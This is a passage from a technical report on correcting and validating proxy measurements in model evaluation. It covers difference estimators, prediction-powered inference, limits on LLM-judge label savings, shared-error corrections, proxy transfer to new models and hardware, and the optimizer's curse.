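The bias may also vary gradually with a property such as size. In 2022, Krishnakumar and colleagues compared the scores that 13 proxies gave neural-network designs with each design's number of parameters, or adjustable values. The table shows correlations for three of the proxies on two collections of designs, along with the correlation between size and real accuracy.

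| | Correlation with size, NAS-Bench-101 | Correlation with size, NAS-Bench-301 |
|---|---|---|
| Real accuracy | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| nwot | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| synflow | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| zen-score | 0.68 | 0.99 |

On NAS-Bench-101, larger networks were hardly more accurate, but all three proxies clearly favored them. This problem persists in more recent work. *CoRA-NAS* (2026) concludes from earlier studies and its own tests that no single proxy reliably beats simple size measures such as parameter count across different kinds of search spaces.

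Removing a proxy's preference for size entirely can make the proxy worse, because size is sometimes a real advantage. Krishnakumar and colleagues divided each proxy's score by a measure of the unwanted property plus a constant that controlled the strength of the correction. For synflow on CIFAR-100, where the property was the number of active operations, removing nearly all of the bias lowered the Pearson correlation with accuracy from 0.68 to 0.64. Reducing the bias only until it matched the relation between the property and real accuracy raised the correlation to 0.71.

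The same approach failed for nwot on NAS-Bench-301, where the proxy favored designs with many convolutions (operations that detect local image patterns). Removing that preference lowered nwot's correlation with accuracy from 0.49 to 0.03, and adjusting it to match the real relation between the number of convolutions and accuracy gave a correlation of only 0.14. A developer therefore needs accuracy measurements from networks of different sizes and types to estimate how strong the correction should be and to check that it helps.

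## Correcting estimates with a small sample of real measurements

Calibration fits a rule to a few fully measured configurations, then uses it to adjust the estimate for every configuration. A developer can also correct a single configuration's estimate by making the target measurement on only some of its cases. A case is one unit of the evaluation, such as a test question or a user's request. The cases with both an estimate and a measurement form the paired sample.

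### The difference estimator

Suppose a configuration has answered 2,000 questions. A language model acting as a judge accepts 78% of the answers as correct. The target measurement is grading by human experts, who are too expensive to grade everything, so the developer gives them 100 answers chosen at random. The judge accepted 80 of these 100 answers, but the experts accept only 74. On the paired sample, the judge is therefore six points too generous, and the corrected estimate is

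*0.78 + (0.74 − 0.80) = 0.72*

This is the difference estimator. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) derives it from an identity. If *yᵢ* is the measurement for case *i*, *fᵢ* is the proxy's estimate and *N* is the number of cases, then

*true average = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)*

The estimates cancel, so this holds for any proxy. The developer knows the first term exactly, because the proxy has scored every case. The second term is the average error, which the developer estimates from the *n* cases in the paired sample. A random sample gives the right average error in expectation, so the corrected estimate is unbiased even if the proxy is poor. The sample has to be random because, if the experts graded only the answers that were hardest for the judge to score, its average error on those would be a poor guide to its error on the rest.

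The standard error depends on how much the proxy's errors vary, not on how large they are on average. Suppose the judge wrongly accepted ten of the 100 answers and wrongly rejected four. The error *y − f* is then −1 in ten cases, +1 in four and 0 in 86, so its variance *s²* is 0.14 − 0.06² = 0.136. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, gives the formula for a random sample from a fixed set of cases:

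*standard error = √((1 − n/N) × s²/n) = √(0.95 × 0.136/100) = 0.036*

The 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.79. Without the judge, the developer would have only the experts' average of 0.74, with a standard error of 0.043, and would need 138 expert grades instead of 100 to match the precision of the corrected estimate. These figures describe accuracy on the 2,000 questions. For accuracy on new questions of the same kind, the corrected estimate's standard error rises slightly, to 0.037.

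More verdicts from the judge would hardly reduce the uncertainty. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) splits the variance, when the proxy's *N* cases and the *n* paired cases are separate samples, into the variance of the estimates divided by *N* and the variance of the errors divided by *n*. With the numbers above, the first term is about 6% of the total, so almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from having 100 expert grades. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 on the 2,000 questions would take about 290 expert grades with the judge and 390 without.

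### Prediction-powered inference

Survey statisticians have used the difference estimator since the 1970s. Machine-learning researchers introduced the same formula in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference, and Mozer points out that the two are identical for averages. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, generalized it by adding a weight, λ (lambda), that controls how much the proxy contributes:

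*corrected estimate = ȳ + λ(f̄ₐ − f̄ₚ)*

Here *ȳ* is the average measurement on the paired sample, *f̄ₐ* is the proxy's average over all cases, and *f̄ₚ* is its average on the paired sample. A weight λ of 0 ignores the proxy, and a weight of 1 gives the difference estimator. In the example, the judge accepted 80% of the paired sample but 78% of all answers, which suggests the sample was slightly easier than average. The formula therefore lowers the experts' 0.74 by up to 0.02, depending on λ. The same approach works for other quantities, such as regression coefficients. Mozer shows that this weighted version, too, has an older equivalent in survey statistics, the generalized regression estimator.

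The best weight follows from the variance. Suppose the proxy has scored so many cases that noise in its overall average is negligible. The variance of the corrected estimate is then

*(σ_y² − 2λ Cov(y, f) + λ²σ_f²)/n*

where *σ_y²* and *σ_f²* are the variances of the measurements and the estimates. This is smallest when λ equals *Cov(y, f)/σ_f²*. Inserting that value leaves

*σ_y²(1 − r²)/n*

where *r* is the Pearson correlation between estimates and measurements. Measurements alone have a variance of *σ_y²/n*, so the proxy makes each measurement worth *1/(1 − r²)* measurements.

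| Correlation *r* | Value of 100 measurements with the proxy |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.8 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 526 |
| 0.95 | 1,026 |

In the example, the covariance is 0.108 and the variance of the judge's verdicts on the paired sample is 0.16, so the best weight is 0.675 and the corrected estimate becomes 0.727. The correlation is 0.62, so if the judge scored an unlimited number of answers, 100 grades would give the same precision as 161 grades without the judge. With a weight of 1, they would give the same precision as 141. If estimates and measurements have equal variance and their correlation is below 0.5, a weight of 1 makes the result less precise than the measurements alone.

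The correlation *r* measures agreement across the cases of one configuration, whereas the ρ used to validate a proxy measures agreement across configurations. A judge that makes many random mistakes on individual answers, at the same rate for every configuration, can still rank the configurations correctly once it has scored enough answers. Its ρ will be high, but its *r* will be low, so it will save few human grades. A constant bias changes neither *r* nor ρ.

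### Limits on saving human labels

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves limits on how far a model judge can reduce the number of human labels needed (the experts' grades in the example). Its first result is that, for yes-or-no scores and randomly chosen cases, no unbiased method of combining the judge's scores with human labels can reduce the number of labels needed by more than a factor of *1/(1 − r²)*. Another unbiased formula would therefore not improve on the weighted correction.

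The second result is that *r²* cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Using the judge then helps at most as much as doubling the number of labels, no matter how many answers it scores.

When a model is 90% accurate, a judge that agrees with the experts 90% of the time can save only a limited number of expert labels. Out of 1,000 answers, the model gets 100 wrong and the judge misjudges just as many. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones, so *r²* is 0.44 and 100 labels give the same precision as 180 would without the judge. If it instead misses 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 correct ones, *r²* is 0.20 and 100 labels are equivalent to only 125. If it accepts every answer, it still agrees with the experts 90% of the time but saves no labels.

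High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a judge will save labels. The same agreement rate saves more labels when the evaluated model is right about half the time. With 50% accuracy and a judge that misjudges 10% of both correct and wrong answers, *r²* is 0.64, and 100 labels give as precise an estimate as 278 would without the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which corrects judge scores with a somewhat different formula, also finds the largest advantage near 50% accuracy.

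Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on real data. On MMLU, they used one model's answers as the answer key for another. This could reduce the number of true labels needed by less than half, and often by much less, except when the strongest models judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, a test of how well chatbots follow instructions, using GPT-4 as the judge came close to halving the number of expert labels needed for some models, but never reached half. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the proof depends only on how accurate the judge is compared with the evaluated model, so it applies to newer models too.

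The limit is looser when judging is easier than answering. For instance, a judge that can check a program by running it may be much more accurate than the model that wrote the program. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model can make labels up to four times as useful, and one that makes a tenth as many, up to 20 times. The proof also assumes that the developer picks cases uniformly at random. Sampling separately from groups of cases can do somewhat better, although in their tests the judge still rarely more than doubled the labels' usefulness.

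Adding more judges does little to overcome the limit, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared a panel of 32 models with human labels on three tasks in which people often disagree. The panel reproduced the distribution of human answers about as accurately as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen human labels per item would. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised that range only to 2.4–4.0 labels.

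With few labels, the correction can make the estimate worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the weighted version is never less precise than labels alone, but only for large samples. The developer has to estimate the best weight from the same few labels, and errors in the weight add noise. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates exactly how much error this adds. For normally distributed data and many proxy scores, the correction helps only if the correlation is above *1/√(n − 2)*, which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.14 for 50.

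Using the same labels to set the weight and compute the final estimate also makes the confidence interval too narrow. In an experiment on protein structures, where the proxy had a correlation of 0.81, nominal 95% intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the labels in half and using each half to set the weight for the other. With 20 labels, this raises the required correlation to 0.35.

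*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules of thumb based on simulations. A judge is worth using if *r²* is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2, and a correction needs at least 15 human labels. By the formula above, using a judge with an *r²* of 0.4 is equivalent to having 67% more labels, and using one with an *r²* of 0.2 is equivalent to having 25% more.

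### One correction for all configurations or one for each

A developer comparing several configurations can pool all the human grades and apply one correction to every configuration, or estimate a separate correction for each. A shared correction shifts every estimate by the same amount, so it leaves the order of the configurations unchanged, while separate corrections can fix an order that the proxy gets wrong.

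In the invented example below, the judge overrates X by three points and Y by eight, perhaps because the judge favors Y's writing style.

| | X | Y | Better configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 75% | 72% | X |
| Judge's average | 78% | 80% | Y |
| Shared correction (−5.5 points) | 72.5% | 74.5% | Y |
| Individual corrections (−3 and −8 points, on average) | 75% | 72% | X |

Mozer proves that the shared correction cancels when X and Y are compared, so the estimated gap is off by exactly the difference between the judge's bias on X and its bias on Y, here five points. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce this error as long as the developer pools them.

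Bias can differ enough between models to reverse their whole ranking. Dorner and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no questions graded against the answers of one model, the judge. If the other models are right wherever the judge is right, any additional correct answers are on questions the judge gets wrong, so they are marked as mistakes. The best model then gets the lowest score. Applying the same correction to every model would not change that order.

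Correcting each configuration individually removes the bias but adds noise. With 100 expert grades per configuration and errors that vary as in the first example, the standard error is 3.6 points for each corrected estimate and 5.1 points for the difference between two of them. The corrected estimates therefore put X ahead of Y only 72% of the time. With 400 grades per configuration, they do so 90% of the time.

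If the judge had overrated both configurations by 5.5 points, its averages over the 2,000 questions would already have ranked X first, which is correct. Correcting each configuration separately, with 100 grades for each, would then have reversed that ranking 28% of the time.

Correcting each configuration individually reduces the overall error when the judge's bias varies between configurations by more than the noise in each correction. If the bias has a standard deviation of τ across configurations, each configuration needs more than about *s²/τ²* labels. With *s²* = 0.136, as in the first example, that is about 55 labels if τ is five percentage points and 340 if τ is two.

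Between these extremes, a developer can correct each family of configurations separately, or move each individual correction toward the shared one, keeping a fraction *τ²/(τ² + s²/n)* of the difference between them. If τ is two points and each configuration has 100 labels, this fraction is 0.23, so an individual correction of −8 points becomes −6.1 when the shared correction is −5.5.

Having the experts grade both configurations' answers to the same questions also helps, because the judge often makes the same mistake on both. If its errors on the two sets have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 5.1 to 3.6 points, and X gets the higher estimate 80% of the time instead of 72%.

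Judge scores may need correction even when they agree closely with expert scores. In Arawjo's simulations, statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores often found nonexistent differences between systems. With many common measures of agreement for numeric scores, this risk was highest when agreement was almost perfect. This is probably because precise scores make even a small difference in bias look statistically significant.

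### Error shared by the proxy and the target

A correction can also lead to a worse choice among several proxies. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) studied this in online retail, where companies test website changes in randomized experiments. The target is a slow and noisy measure such as long-term profit, so companies look for a faster metric that predicts it. They usually compare candidates by how closely each one's effects followed the target's across past experiments.

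The two effects in each experiment come from the same customers, so they share random error. If the group that sees the new version happens to contain more big spenders, both the number of orders and the profit will look better, even if the change had no effect. The observed covariance between a proxy's effects and the target's effects is therefore the sum of two parts:

*observed covariance = covariance of the true effects + covariance of the shared error*

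Several large technology companies have developed methods that estimate the second part and subtract it. This improves the estimate of the first part, but Provenzano shows that it can worsen the ranking of the candidates. In an example with two candidates, A is the better proxy and also has more shared error.

| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of the true effects | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
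| Covariance of the shared error | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Observed covariance | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| After exact correction | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Both rankings are correct on average, but the correction shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2 and hardly changes the noise, which comes mainly from the limited number of experiments. If the gap has a standard error of 0.4, for example, the uncorrected ranking is right 98% of the time and the corrected one 69%. To be right equally often, the corrected ranking needs a standard error a quarter as large. This takes 16 times as many experiments, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size.

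The example depends on the better proxy having more shared error. If B's shared error were 1.4 instead of 0.4, the observed values would be 2.0 and 2.2. The uncorrected ranking would then usually be wrong, and running more experiments would make the wrong order more likely.

### The disjoint-halves test

Provenzano tested which situation applied in a collection of 262 experiments with 69 candidate metrics. The target was profit during the experiment and the following four weeks. For each experiment, Provenzano randomly split the customers into two halves and compared each candidate's effect in one half with the target's effect in the other. The random errors in the two halves are unrelated because the customers are different, so the agreement between halves reflects only the true effects, and Provenzano did not need to estimate the shared error.

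Candidates with more shared error tended to be better proxies. The rankings by shared error and by agreement between halves had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.80). That interval is too narrow because 55 of the candidates are combinations of the same 14 basic metrics. Among those 14 alone, the correlation was 0.50 and its interval included zero.

To measure the effect on rankings, Provenzano simulated collections of 262 experiments with the same statistical properties as the real collection. Every correction used the exact covariance of the shared error, so none lost accuracy through a poor estimate of it. The last column comes from a separate run with the same settings.

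| Treatment of the shared error | Pairwise agreement with the true ranking | Share of the true top five found |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, with a correction only for noise in the proxy | 0.854 | 0.52 |
| Kept, no correction | 0.817 | 0.67 |
| Partly removed | 0.788 | 0.41 |
| Removed, result expressed as a slope | 0.730 | 0.34 |
| Removed and rescaled (strongest correction) | 0.643 | 0.21 |

The mildest correction ranked the whole list best, but the uncorrected estimates identified more of the top five. A variant of the strongest correction also divides by an estimate of how much the target's true effects vary. It reached only 0.421, largely because it often produced no valid score.

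Provenzano then repeated the simulation without any shared error. Agreement for the uncorrected method fell from 0.817 to 0.602, while agreement for the strongest correction barely changed, at 0.632. The uncorrected method had therefore led because the shared error contained information. With an unlimited number of experiments, the strongest correction would rank every pair correctly, while the uncorrected method would rank only 91% of them correctly.

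The support from real data was weaker. Provenzano ranked the candidates on half of the experiments and scored them on the other half by how much the target improved when a developer followed each candidate's signals. The correlation between ranking and score averaged 0.249 without correction and 0.124 with the strongest correction. No single difference between methods was statistically significant, but the order of the methods closely matched their order in the simulation.

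This comparison also used separate customers to make each decision and to measure its result. When Provenzano used the same customers for both, the uncorrected method's score rose from 0.249 to 0.562, so more than half of its apparent success would have come from error shared by the decision and the result.

### When removing shared error pays

In the simulations, the benefit of a correction depended on the number of experiments and on the target's reliability (how much of the variation in its measured effects is real). The table shows the smallest tested number of experiments at which full removal on the slope scale ranked candidates better than no correction. Provenzano tested only five numbers of experiments, from 20 to 1,000, so the true thresholds may be somewhat lower.

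| Reliability of the target | Smallest tested number of experiments at which removal helped |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | None up to 1,000 |
| 0.37 | 1,000 |
| 0.60 | 262 |
| 0.95 | 50 |

The reliability of the real target was only 0.104. A few experiments with unusually large effects also dominated the comparisons, so the collection was less informative than its size suggests. For the typical candidate, it was about as informative as ten equally influential experiments. A third condition is whether the shared error favors the better proxies. If it doesn't, removing the error does less harm and may be necessary to get the right order.

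### Applying this to model evaluation

The closest equivalent in AI engineering is choosing between several proxies, such as different judges or subsets of questions, by how well each follows the target measurement across configurations. Configurations correspond to experiments, and questions to customers. The proxy and the target share error whenever they use the same questions. For example, if a 400-question test includes the proxy's 100 questions, a configuration that gets lucky on those 100 will look better on both.

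By the same arithmetic as in the two-candidate example, an unbiased correction can still make the ranking worse. The disjoint-halves test also applies here. A developer can calculate the proxy on a random half of the questions and the target measurement on the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. This removes error from the choice of questions, but removing error from other shared sources, such as a busy machine that slows down both latency measurements, requires separate runs.

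Evaluators have to check each time whether shared error favors the better proxies. A judge that agrees with experts answer by answer will have more shared error and will often rank configurations better. But a proxy such as answer length may correlate with quality among one configuration's answers, while another configuration merely pads its answers. Length would then have a lot of shared error but be a bad proxy.

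*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that a related correction, which removes a judge's preference for long answers, helped where length was only a matter of presentation. But on Nectar, a collection of ranked chatbot answers in which the better answers were longer, it lowered the share of the true top two answers found from 0.58 to 0.52.

The thresholds in Provenzano's table are specific to that collection. Accuracy tests often have a much higher reliability than 0.104, which favors correction. It was 0.89, for example, when all configurations answered the same 400 questions and their true accuracies lay near 90% with a standard deviation of three points. But validation tests often include only about 20 configurations, fewer than the 50 experiments that removal needed even at a reliability of 0.95. Provenzano could also estimate the shared error very precisely, because a typical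 experiment had more than two million customers in each group. A developer with a few hundred questions would have to subtract a much noisier estimate, which makes correction less attractive. Comparing the corrected and uncorrected rankings on configurations and questions that neither has used is therefore a better guide than the table.

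## When a validated proxy stops holding

Developers validate a proxy on the configurations they have, then use it on others. Newer models, different training settings, another task or new hardware can each change the proxy's errors. When developers search a very large number of configurations, those with the highest estimates also tend to be ones that the proxy overestimates.

### New models

Benchmark subsets save the most money on new models, which are often better than every model used to validate the subset. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 ways of estimating a model's accuracy on a full benchmark from its answers to 50 questions. It used 19 benchmarks, each with complete results for at least 84 models. The simplest method averages the scores on 50 random questions. The other ten also use the complete results of some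 known models.

In one test, the known models were a random three quarters of the total, and the methods estimated the accuracy of the rest. In the other, the known models were the weaker half, and the methods estimated the accuracy of the top 30%. The table shows the average error of four methods in percentage points.

| Method | New models similar to the known ones | New models stronger than the known ones |
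|---|---|---|
| Average over 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression from 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| GP-IRT, which models question difficulty and model ability | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Augmented inverse-propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression was among the best methods for models similar to those it was fitted to, but among the worst for stronger models. Its error on stronger models was still 11.1 points with 200 questions instead of 50, so most of that error must be systematic bias rather than noise. This is probably because a regression fitted to weaker models pulls its predictions toward those models' scores.

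Augmented inverse-propensity weighting was the only one of the ten methods that still had a lower average error than the simple average on stronger models, and it did better on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. For each new model, it fits a regression that uses the known models' results on a question to predict whether the new model will answer it correctly. It then corrects the average prediction by the regression's average error on the 50 answered questions. The formula simplifies to the difference estimator from the previous section, with the known models' results as the proxy. If the new model is unlike the known ones, the regression predicts poorly and the method loses its advantage, but the correction keeps the bias small.

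The gain on stronger models was modest. With 50 questions, the method reduced the error of the simple average by 12.6%, roughly as much as adding 15 questions would. With 200 questions, it reduced the error by 2.3%, about as much as adding ten. Doubling the number of random questions from 50 to 100 helped much more, reducing the simple average's error from 4.6 to 3.1 points.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that no method beats a simple average over twice as many questions, even for similar models. But in their averaged results, the best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50 questions, while the simple average had an error of 3.3 points with 100.

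The paper reports errors in scores, not rankings. A regression that underestimates every strong model by about 13 points could still rank them correctly. Ndzomga's study of agent benchmarks did measure rankings. It held out agents in several ways, chose a subset of tasks using the other agents, and compared predictions from that subset with the full results. The table shows averages over benchmarks and methods of choosing tasks.

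| Agents held out | ρ | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| All agents with one scaffold | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Each agent, using only earlier ones | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| A random fifth | 0.86 | 0.46 |

ρ fell only slightly for new scaffolds and later dates, while R², which measures how well the scores match, fell much further. Ndzomga attributes the fall in R² to the change of scaffold or date. The last row casts doubt on this, because a random fifth of the agents does not differ systematically from the rest, yet R² was even lower. Small test groups may explain much of the fall. Most of the benchmarks had results for fewer than 40 agents, so a fifth of them is eight or fewer.

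The evidence that rankings hold is strongest for Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks with results for 101 agents and 23 scaffolds. About half of the agents arrived in the three and a half months after its launch, and they used 17 scaffolds that the original group did not. Rankings on the selected medium-difficulty tasks correlated with rankings on the full benchmark at a ρ of 0.986 when one agent at a time was left out, 0.984 for new scaffolds and 0.975 for later agents. The other benchmarks had only two scaffolds each, so they are a weak test of how well rankings transfer to new ones. All the ρ values are somewhat too high because the selected tasks are part of the full benchmark, making up about 39 of the 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench.

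Rankings are likely to fail when new agents solve nearly all of the selected tasks. A task that half of today's agents solve separates them well, but it no longer helps to rank agents if the next generation solves it almost every time. Ndzomga warns that a sudden jump in capability can make the selected tasks obsolete faster than gradual progress does, and recommends running the full benchmark when this happens.

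*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* tests its method, BenchPress, on new models. BenchPress predicts the missing scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. For each of 27 models, it used only scores from models released earlier and a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. However, these medians include the known scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 30 scores and ten are known, the median over all 30 is about the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 that BenchPress predicted. Part of the improvement from five to ten known scores therefore comes from including more zeros.

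### New training settings

The learning-rate problem from the first section is an example of how a change in training settings can reverse a proxy's ranking. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* compares DCLM, a collection of web text, with a version from which the researchers removed more repeated text. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on each, using two similar learning rates that developers might choose. The original collection gave better results at the lower rate, both in predicting unseen text and on five benchmarks, but the stricter version did better on both at the slightly higher rate.

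The paper explains such reversals with a single training step. If *η* is the learning rate, the improvement from one step is approximately

*improvement = aη − bη²*

Here *a* measures how well the training data points the model toward better performance on the validation text, and *b* measures how much is lost because the step overshoots. At small learning rates, *a* determines which dataset is better. At larger ones, *b* can reverse the order, as in this invented example:

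| Learning rate | Dataset A (*a* = 10, *b* = 60) | Dataset B (*a* = 9, *b* = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.304 | 0.296 |
| 0.06 | 0.384 | 0.396 |

To fix this, the researchers train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 data recipes, which differed in the collection used, the mix of sources, the quality filter and the removal of repeated text. For the target measurement, they trained larger models with up to a billion parameters and tuned the training settings separately for each recipe. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

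At the usual learning rate, recipe rankings from three kinds of small model correlated with GPT2-Large's ranking at ρ below 0.75. At low learning rates, ρ was above 0.92 for all three. In a separate comparison with a billion-parameter model, a low rate raised ρ above 0.95. When developers train large models on only the small models' top few recipes, validation loss (the error in predicting unseen text) can be more than 0.25 above the best available if the small models were trained at the usual rate. With low rates, the difference was close to zero.

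The one-step formula does not explain why a low rate should identify the better dataset after tuning. In the example above, A is better at every learning rate below 0.05. But the greatest possible improvement, *a²/(4b)*, is 0.417 for A and 0.506 for B, so a developer who tunes the learning rate should choose B. The evidence for the remedy comes from the experiments and from a proof for a simplified kind of network. The experiments cover only models that see each text once. The 23 recipes also include some very different collections, which makes a high ρ easier to reach than it would be among 23 versions of one filter.

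A validation that uses the same training settings for every dataset, as in *DataDecide*, cannot show which dataset would be best after tuning, because the large models' ranking depends on those settings too.

### New tasks

Li and colleagues tested whether FlowCompile's component measurements from one benchmark can be used for another. They used the profiles from MATH-500's competition problems to choose configurations for GSM8K's school problems. This was a fairly easy transfer because the workflow was the same.

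| Source of the profiles | ρ for latency | ρ for accuracy | Expected utility on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.98 | 0.93 | 88.8 |
| MATH-500 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 86.4 |

Latency transferred better than accuracy, probably because it depends mainly on the model and the token budget, while the benefit of a larger model also depends on how hard the problems are. A small model may do almost as well on easy problems, so profiles from MATH-500 can overstate what a larger model adds there.

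The normal formula used earlier converts a ρ of 0.76 to a pairwise agreement of about 0.78, or roughly 40 wrong pairs out of 190. A ρ of 0.93 corresponds to about 20 wrong pairs. Part of the difference may be due to chance. If each ρ comes from a separate sample of 20 configurations, a gap this large would arise about one time in ten even if both sets of profiles were equally good.

Li and colleagues call the transferred result competitive, but its expected utility on GSM8K is slightly below the best alternative method's 87.2, so reusing the profiles lost FlowCompile's advantage on this benchmark. Reuse did avoid profiling 325 component settings, which could justify the loss for a developer who needs a quick first choice. The paper includes no test of transfer between different kinds of task, such as from mathematics to programming.

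### New hardware

In 2021, Lu and colleagues compared how 10,000 image-recognition networks rank by latency on different devices. ρ was above 0.98 between any two of four mobile devices, but only 0.78 between one of them, a Samsung tablet, and a desktop processor, and 0.72 between the tablet and a desktop GPU. Selecting networks for the tablet using latencies from either desktop device gave much worse results than using the tablet's own latencies.

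They explain the difference by what limits a device's speed. A network takes at least as long as its arithmetic requires and at least as long as moving its data requires, so roughly

*latency = max(operations / arithmetic speed, bytes / memory speed)*

If arithmetic is the limit for every network on both devices, the network with fewer operations is faster on both, so the order stays the same. The order also stays the same if memory is always the limit. It can change when some networks are limited by arithmetic on one device and by memory on the other. Suppose network X needs 8 billion operations and 1 billion bytes, and network Y needs 6 billion operations and 2 billion bytes. Both devices below move 10 billion bytes per second.

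| Device | Network X | Network Y | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion operations per second | 0.8 s | 0.6 s | Y |
| 100 billion operations per second | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | X |

Both networks are limited by arithmetic on the slower device and by memory on the faster one. A developer could therefore invalidate the proxy by upgrading the processor, even if the software and networks stay the same.

Lu and colleagues recommend measuring 30 to 50 networks on each new device and adapting the proxy if ρ is below a threshold such as 0.9. This is enough to distinguish a ρ of 0.98 from one of 0.72, but not to settle cases near the threshold, since an observed ρ of 0.9 from 30 networks has a 95% interval from about 0.77 to 0.96. They also argue that a ρ of 0.9 for latency is sufficient because accuracy estimates are no better. This argument is weak because latency errors add to accuracy errors.

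Later work replaced the single proxy device with predictors that learn from several devices and adapt to a new one using a few measurements. Akhauri and Abdelfattah (2024), in *On Latency Predictors for Neural Architecture Search*, point out that earlier studies tested such predictors on new devices that closely resembled the training devices. They tested two older predictors, HELP and MultiPredict, and their own, NASFLAT, on similar and dissimilar devices. They gave each predictor 20 measurements from the new device. The table shows ρ for two collections of network designs.

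| Predictor | NAS-Bench-201, similar devices | NAS-Bench-201, dissimilar devices | FBNet, similar devices | FBNet, dissimilar devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELP | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| MultiPredict | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| NASFLAT | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

The three predictors look almost equally good on similar devices and differ greatly only on dissimilar ones, where even the best predictor is unreliable for FBNet. When the training devices were all GPUs, adding more measurements from them sometimes made predictions worse for other kinds of device.

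A low ρ across devices does not always lead to a bad choice. In Dong and colleagues' comparison of Ascend and Nvidia chips, ρ was only about 0.7, but the three fastest configurations on one system included the fastest on the other.

### The optimizer's curse

A proxy can also mislead a developer even if nothing has changed since its validation. When a developer chooses the configuration with the highest of many noisy estimates, that estimate is probably too high, because configurations with positive errors are more likely to rank first. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

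The effect is easiest to calculate when all configurations are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The probability that all *N* errors are below *x* is *Φ(x/σ)ᴺ*, where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The expected value of the largest error follows from this:

| Configurations | Expected excess of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
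| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ |

With an error of two percentage points, the top scorer among 1,000 equally good configurations would look 6.5 points better than it is. Among a million, it would look almost ten points better. The overestimate grows slowly because very large errors are rare in a normal distribution.

Configurations usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose true accuracies have a standard deviation *s* of three points and the proxy's errors have a standard deviation *e* of two. On average, the real share of the winner's lead equals the reliability, *s²/(s² + e²)*, which is 69% here. For 1,000 configurations, this gives the following values, in points above the average configuration:

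| | Accuracy above average |
|---|---|
| Winner's estimate | 11.7 |
| Winner's true accuracy | 8.1 |
| Best available configuration | 9.7 |

The choice is still good, with a regret of 1.6 points. But the developer would expect 3.6 points more than it delivers, which could be a serious mistake if the configuration has to meet an accuracy requirement.

The curse also makes the choice itself worse when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose half of 1,000 equally good configurations have an error of one point and the other half have an error of four. The highest estimate in the first half will be about three points too high, and the highest in the second half about 12, so the winner will almost always come from the noisier half. A family of configurations with slightly lower accuracy can win in the same way if its estimates are much noisier.

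### Shared components

Estimates built from component measurements have correlated errors. In the workflow from the start of this report, with five components and 20 settings for each, 3.2 million estimates depend on only 100 measured accuracies. If the measured accuracy of one setting is two points too high, the error affects the estimates for all 160,000 configurations that use that setting.

This leaves less room for extreme errors. Suppose the error of a configuration is roughly the sum of five independent component errors. To give the whole configuration a standard deviation of σ, each component error must have a standard deviation of σ/√5. If all configurations are equally good, the winner combines the most overestimated setting of each component. The largest of 20 errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero, so the total excess is

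*5 × 1.87 × σ/√5 = 4.2σ*

With 3.2 million independent errors it would be 5.1σ, so the components' limited number of settings reduces the excess by less than a fifth.

Selection inflates the highest proxy score less when configurations share part of their error, because the shared part cannot help one configuration beat another. If the errors of any two configurations have a correlation of *c*, this inflation is multiplied by √(1 − *c*). With a correlation of 0.75, the inflation among a million configurations falls from 4.9σ to 2.4σ, where σ is the standard deviation of each configuration's error. The shared error can still make every proxy score too high.

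Shared components also make the leading configurations alike. If the proxy badly overestimates one setting of the component that merges answers, most of the top ten may use that setting. Measuring all ten would largely repeat the same mistake, so it is better for the shortlist to include different settings for each component.

### Correcting for the search

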